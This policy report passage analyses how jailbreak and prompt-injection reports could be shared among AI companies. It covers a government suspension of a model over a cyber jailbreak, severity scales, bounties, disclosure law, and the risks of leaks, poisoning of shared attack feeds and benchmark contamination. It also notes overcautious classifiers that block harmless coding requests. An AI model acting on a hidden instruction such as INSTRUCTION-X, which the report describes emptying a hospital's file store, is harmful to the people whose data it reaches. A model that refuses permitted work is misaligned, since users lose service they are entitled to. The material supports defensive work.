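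The government said it had acted to protect national security. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, and cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says officials reportedly considered export controls the fastest way to limit misuse. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable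 to general release.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it lists, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

Several outside commentators were also sceptical of the order. Techzine called the jailbreak minor at most and the response outsized, but admitted it knew few specifics. It also mentioned an account of the US National Security Agency using Mythos to break into classified systems within hours, which helps explain officials' worry about a model with the same underlying abilities. Willison (2026) quoted an assessment that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing this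 ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. CNAS noted that the two accounts conflicted, took no side on severity, and blamed the lack of a standing process for judging such reports.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, although users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive. Anthropic did not say how much more often it flagged them.

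Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request, the fix may mostly change which Anthropic model answers. The fix would matter more if someone used the same technique to reach abilities that only Fable has.

The government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

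Nobody appears to have published figures on whether companies reported more or fewer jailbreaks after the case, so its effect on reporting can only be inferred. The case probably encouraged outside researchers, since a report about someone else's model produced a fix within weeks. It also led Anthropic to open a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne where anyone can report a possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may tell other affected vendors, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They receive no payment.

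For a developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model, the case is more likely a deterrent. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of leading to a suspension that costs the developer 200. This adds 4 to the expected cost of reporting, raising it from 3 to 7. The other company's report is worth only 5, so the developer would stay silent even if that meant losing access to the pool. Staying silent is also risky, though, because someone else may find the same jailbreak and take it to the government first. That risk gives developers a reason to tell officials early, but little reason to tell competitors.

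### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious the Amazon finding was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It uses four axes to assign one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

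| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | It works for a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
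| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, the scorer may use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. For example, the scorer might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon.

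The appendix uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component found in a huge number of programs, to show how a jailbreak's score can change over time. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak scores CJS-0. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the same output would have helped an attacker greatly then. A jailbreak that worked only for Log4Shell would still have scored zero for breadth, but the scorer could have raised the final level because the flaw was new and so many programs contained it.

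A sharing body that uses the scale would therefore need to date every score and redo it as public tools improve. Scorers can't use their judgement to lower a score, but it can still fall when it is recalculated with a new baseline.

The appendix also rates the extremes, with CJS-4 for a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks and CJS-0 for a textbook example of SQL injection, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

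If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers no added capability and would presumably score CJS-0. Anthropic had proposed a scale that would hardly count the jailbreak that had just led the government to take its model offline. It is reasonable for a scale to measure what an attacker gains, but the score depends heavily on who picks the tools for comparison.

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, so it would often score jailbreaks of its own model. It would have an incentive to score them low, to avoid an emergency repair and bad publicity. The rule against lowering a score applies only at the last step, so the developer could still choose low scores on the individual axes. The person who found the jailbreak has the opposite incentive, because a high score brings more credit and perhaps a larger reward. A government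 that has already intervened would also prefer a score that justifies its decision.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their scoring rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and each override would appear in published statistics. CNAS instead wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to set up a standing process to reproduce jailbreaks, test them on several developers' models and assess them. CNAS's four axes include whether a jailbreak works only for a single reply or also during an agent's long tasks, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately.

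The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says the framework scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little to existing tools can't score highly just because it is easy to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The Forum's members develop the models the framework would rate, so it is still unclear who should do the scoring.

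Both scales measure how much a jailbreak helps someone carry out cyberattacks, so neither suits INSTRUCTION-X. The hidden instruction gives the attacker no new hacking skill, but it can still empty a hospital's file store. A body that shares attacks among B to F would need a scale based on the data an attack can reach and the actions it can trigger.

### Paying for reports, protecting them or requiring them

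Bounties increase the reward for reporting an attack, protected schemes make reporting less risky, and legal duties penalise failure to report. Each approach also affects which attacks people report and how they describe them.

A bounty pays the finder, who may have no other reason to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk that, without well-paid legitimate channels, some finders might sell their jailbreaks on a black market. But bounties can also keep an attack from other companies that need to know about it. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Participants in Anthropic's programme need its consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. If the jailbreak also works on another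 developer's model, the finder may not be free to say so.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the exact prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. They also criticise bounties that run for only a month or two, because these give researchers a reason to withhold an attack until the next bounty opens. Both have an interest in better terms for outside testers, since Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

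The payment rules also influence what people look for. The scoring formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which belongs to a bounty programme for generative AI, is

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F),

where V, M and S are the shares of the tested vendors, models and harmful subjects for which the technique works, and F is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works for 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects with 80% fidelity scores 6.95. One that works perfectly on a single model but can't be adapted to other subjects would score only 3.65. Paying by this score would favour techniques that many operators need to test for, but it would undervalue a flaw in one widely used assistant.

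Aviation has long protected people who voluntarily report safety problems. Under NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no crime or accident. NASA removes identifying details before it releases the reports. A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of failed attacks and near misses, which the law seldom requires anyone to report. Companies that expect an investigation would report more often, to gain protection, than companies that think nobody will find out, so the number of reports would be a poor measure of how common an attack is.

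Laws can require companies to report attacks they would otherwise keep quiet about, but the main AI laws focus on severe harm and apply to large model developers, not to an operator like A.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | What the report says about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for the first report under the code of practice | Inputs used and any safeguards circumvented, as part of the analysis of causes |
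| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A short, plain statement of what happened |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | A similar short statement |

The EU rules come closest to producing material for tests. The AI Act also requires these developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, even when no incident occurs. But its code of practice is voluntary, and developers that haven't signed it can show compliance in other ways.

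Neither US state law requires companies to report a jailbreak just because it succeeded. California requires them to report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also requires them to report a few other events, such as theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly not have qualified, since nobody appears to have been harmed. B also couldn't build a test from a short, plain statement.

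A high reporting threshold gives a developer a reason to decide that an incident falls just below it. A low one would bring in reports of more attacks, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. If the law demands a full explanation within days, developers will guess at the cause, and a test built on a wrong guess may miss the attack. If the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, a developer that investigates slowly gains time. Legislators could reduce the pressure to guess by requiring a brief early notice and allowing several weeks for the technical details, including the exact input that other companies need for a test.

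## How can a shared feed be misused or corrupted?

If companies report, the sharing body will hold a growing collection of attacks that work on real systems. Attackers could steal the collection or plant false entries in it. Developers could train their models to pass the tests built from it. A mistake in the feed could also reach every member on the same day.

### Leaks and levels of access

An attacker who stole a copy of INSTRUCTION-X's test record wouldn't have to develop the attack themselves. They could use it on any company that hadn't yet fixed its assistant, and small operators would often be the last to fix theirs.

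Microsoft has faced a suspected leak of this kind. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how a flaw works. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and breached more than 400 government agencies and companies. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) says it was unclear how the hackers had discovered the flaws, but Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked them.

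Microsoft then restricted access for partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws (2)* (2025). Windows Central reports that these partners now get "a more general written description" instead of code, at the same time as the patch, so they receive it later than before.

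A sharing body has similar choices.

| Release | Who can test for the attack | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full test to a few vetted members, immediately | Those members | A working attack, if one member leaks it |
| General description to everyone, immediately | Anyone who can write a test from it | An idea that still needs work |
| Full test to everyone, after a delay | Everyone, but late | A working attack, after the members have made repairs |
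| Full test to everyone, immediately | Everyone | A working attack before most companies have made repairs |

A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 6% with six recipients and 63% with 100. But a small, vetted group leaves out many of the operators that most need the tests. A description of an attack can be shared with all of them, but the resulting tests are weaker.

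Delaying publication of a test protects members more than outsiders. Suppose members need 3 days to repair their assistants and outsiders need 10. If the sharing body publishes the full test immediately, imitators have 3 days to use it against members and 10 days against outsiders. If it waits two weeks, members have already made their repairs, but imitators still have 10 days against outsiders, who have also gone two weeks without a warning about the original attacker. The delay protects outsiders only if someone else, such as the model provider, repairs their systems in the meantime, and nobody can do that centrally for open-weight models.

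To limit misuse, the sharing body could send the full test only to vetted members and give everyone else a description and a suggested temporary block. It could share the test more widely once the main providers have fixed the weakness. Traffic Light Protocol labels would show recipients how far they may pass the test on, but wouldn't stop a dishonest recipient from sharing it further. Giving each recipient a slightly different wording would help trace a leak, but would make members' results harder to compare.

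MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is stricter. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) publish the kinds of attack they used, the scoring rules and overall results for eight models. They withhold the prompts, templates and code, which only authorised auditors and researchers can examine. Because nobody can take back a published attack, they treated every disclosure decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. Most readers therefore can't check the results.

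### False and planted reports

Many bad reports will probably be honest mistakes, such as reporting a tutorial as an injection. A dishonest report could do more damage. For example, a competitor could report Company B's ordinary newsletters as attacks, hoping that other members' filters would block them.

An honest member can also pass on harmful material, because attackers write the messages it reports. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 paper, found that when a developer retrains a classifier on observed attacks, attackers can corrupt it with material that makes up as little as 1% of the training data.

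The first defence is provenance, a record of who sent each report, when they sent it and who has changed it since. If a member proves unreliable, the sharing body can withdraw all of that member's reports, and the other members can retrain their filters without them. However, anyone who stole this record could identify A as the source of INSTRUCTION-X. B can also learn little from provenance about a text that an attacker wrote and A forwarded in good faith.

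Independent confirmation checks the attack itself. An analyst at the sharing body repeats A's replay and the control run. INSTRUCTION-X passes this check, and B's newsletter fails because it doesn't make the assistant do anything harmful. The check takes staff time and can't show whether a real attack would also be good training data.

Using a report as a test is much less risky for members than training on it. A bad training example can change the filter that handles real mail, whereas a bad test produces a wrong result in a copy of the assistant.

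The sharing body can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one contributor. Keeping each contributor below the 1% in *Rapid Poison* would require more than 100 contributors. With only six contributing equally, each would supply about 17%. The body would also have to apply the limit after generating variants, because one report expanded into 1,000 examples makes up 1% of a set of 100,000. A limit this strict would discard many useful reports from large providers, which see the most attacks, and it wouldn't restrain an attacker whose messages reach several members.

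Before releasing a retrained filter, the sharing body should run the old and new versions on the same attacks and the same harmless messages. An average can hide a narrow fault. Suppose the new filter wrongly blocks every message about one product, and such messages make up 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 harmless messages has a 74% chance of containing none of them:

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

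Testers should include harmless messages on many subjects in their tests and read every one that the new filter blocks but the old one allows. They can also retrain the filter without one contributor's reports and see what changes. Repeating this for every contributor would take a lot of time and computing power, so they might do it only for new members or for reports that produce unexpected results.

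### When shared tests become training data

When members train their models on shared attacks, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows, the models may pass the shared tests only because they have learned how to respond to those particular attacks.

The most direct recent evidence comes from general benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and one new question from each of 20 benchmarks. Some models answered the question and then wrote out other test questions and answers that were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

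When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

Similar signs appear in finished models. On 9 of 63 benchmark tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules found only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so some may be wrong.

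For safety classifiers, the evidence is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models' training data included the public prompts but doesn't demonstrate it. The new prompts may simply have been harder, since many of them presented harmful requests as business or research tasks.

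Contamination doesn't always change test scores much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, discloses that the classifier's training data overlapped with some of its tests. On one set of attacks, removing the entire contaminated category lowered the detection rate only from 80.6% to 78.4%. The removal also changed the mix of attacks, so the comparison isn't exact.

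Training can also teach a model to recognise the form of known jailbreaks without improving its judgement of the requests they contain. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same harmful requests stated plainly. This could be due to genuine robustness, errors by the automatic judges, or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. A model with that tendency might also refuse harmless requests written in the same style.

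### Holding tests back and replacing them

The usual safeguard is to withhold some tests from everyone who trains on the feed. MLCommons divides the prompts for its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official one. The organisation running a feed could release four fifths of its attack patterns and keep the rest for its own tests of members' systems. If a member's assistant resists nearly all the released attacks but few of the withheld ones, it has probably learned to resist those particular attacks more than attacks in general.

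The sharing body should withhold whole attack patterns for testing, because a paraphrase of a released attack would be too easy a test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which injection detectors scored several points higher on ordinary test splits than on datasets left entirely out of training.

But B can't prepare for an attack that the sharing body keeps secret. If the sharing body withheld INSTRUCTION-X to keep a measurement valid, B would remain exposed to that attack. The sharing body should release any serious attack seen in real use and withhold attacks produced by its own testers or competitions, even though this makes the measurement somewhat less realistic.

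Withheld tests also become less reliable with use, because the provider of a hosted model receives the text in each run and could later train on it. The sharing body can forbid such training by contract. It can also release the old tests every few months and withhold new ones. It should keep some tests withheld for two rounds so that scores can be compared between rounds.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies five ways that information can inflate a score. A private test set blocks only the first, in which the test itself enters the training data. At least three of the others could affect tests built from shared attacks. The training data may include the published article on which the test is based. Training may have made the general form of the test so familiar that new wording makes little difference. An agent may find the answer during the run,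 for example in a file left in the test environment.

For the second and third problems on that list, Angulo and colleagues recommend changing or regenerating tests and isolating and reviewing each run. For INSTRUCTION-X, this would mean creating a new mailbox and a new user task, and logging everything the assistant opened. The five types may be hard to apply consistently, since two outside reviewers often disagreed when using them to classify documents.

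### Shared blind spots and faulty updates

Suppose five companies use filters that each miss 1 attack pattern in 10. If the filters' gaps are independent, only 1 pattern in 100,000 gets past all five. If the companies all use the same filter, 1 in 10 does, and an attacker who finds a gap at one company can use it at the other four. Buying from different suppliers may not make the gaps independent, because suppliers can train on the same public attacks. In Young's study, all ten classifiers, which came from seven organisations, did worse on the new prompts.

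A shared filter can also block legitimate work everywhere at once. The best-known precedent is an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' computers on 19 July 2024. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines ran critical services. Mobile World Live reported disruption to businesses from airlines to broadcasters.

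CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update whose rules for detecting new attack techniques were written for 21 inputs, while the software on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The new update required a specific value, so the software tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

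Several of CrowdStrike's checks had missed the fault. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input, and its validation program checked the rules as if the software would supply all 21. CrowdStrike also classed the rules as configuration data, not code, and released them without a staged rollout. A sharing body might be tempted to treat new filter rules the same way and skip the checks it would apply to software.

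An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, is a closer parallel to a faulty AI filter. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot, and refreshes the model's list of input features every few minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). On 18 November 2025, a database change added duplicates to the list, which pushed it past the limit of 200 features, and much of the network began returning errors. On an older version of the software, the model gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots blocked many real visitors. Cloudflare got most traffic flowing again after about three hours by restoring an earlier list.

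CrowdStrike now tests new rules on a small group, then releases them to successively larger groups and withdraws them if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. After its November outage, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off quickly.

These safeguards delay protection. If a filter against INSTRUCTION-X goes to one member on day 8, to two more on day 9 and to the rest on day 10, the last group waits two days longer than the first. In the earlier example, where use of an attack halves every five days, the share of its use still to come falls from 33% to 25% over those two days. The temptation to skip stages is strongest when an attack is urgent. On 5 December 2025, while rolling out protection against a critical flaw in widely used web software, Cloudflare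 applied a related change to its whole network without a gradual rollout, according to Cyber Daily. The resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles, TechInformed reported.

The sharing body can send tests to everyone immediately, because a faulty test runs only in a copy of the assistant and at worst delays the members' next releases until someone corrects it. Filters need the staged release. B can first let a new filter record what it would have blocked without blocking anything, but the filter doesn't protect B during that time.

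B can reduce shared blind spots by writing some tests of its own or subscribing to a second feed, but either would add to its costs. It could also wait for other members to try each new filter first. If every member waited, nobody would discover the faults, so the sharing body would have to make members take turns going first.
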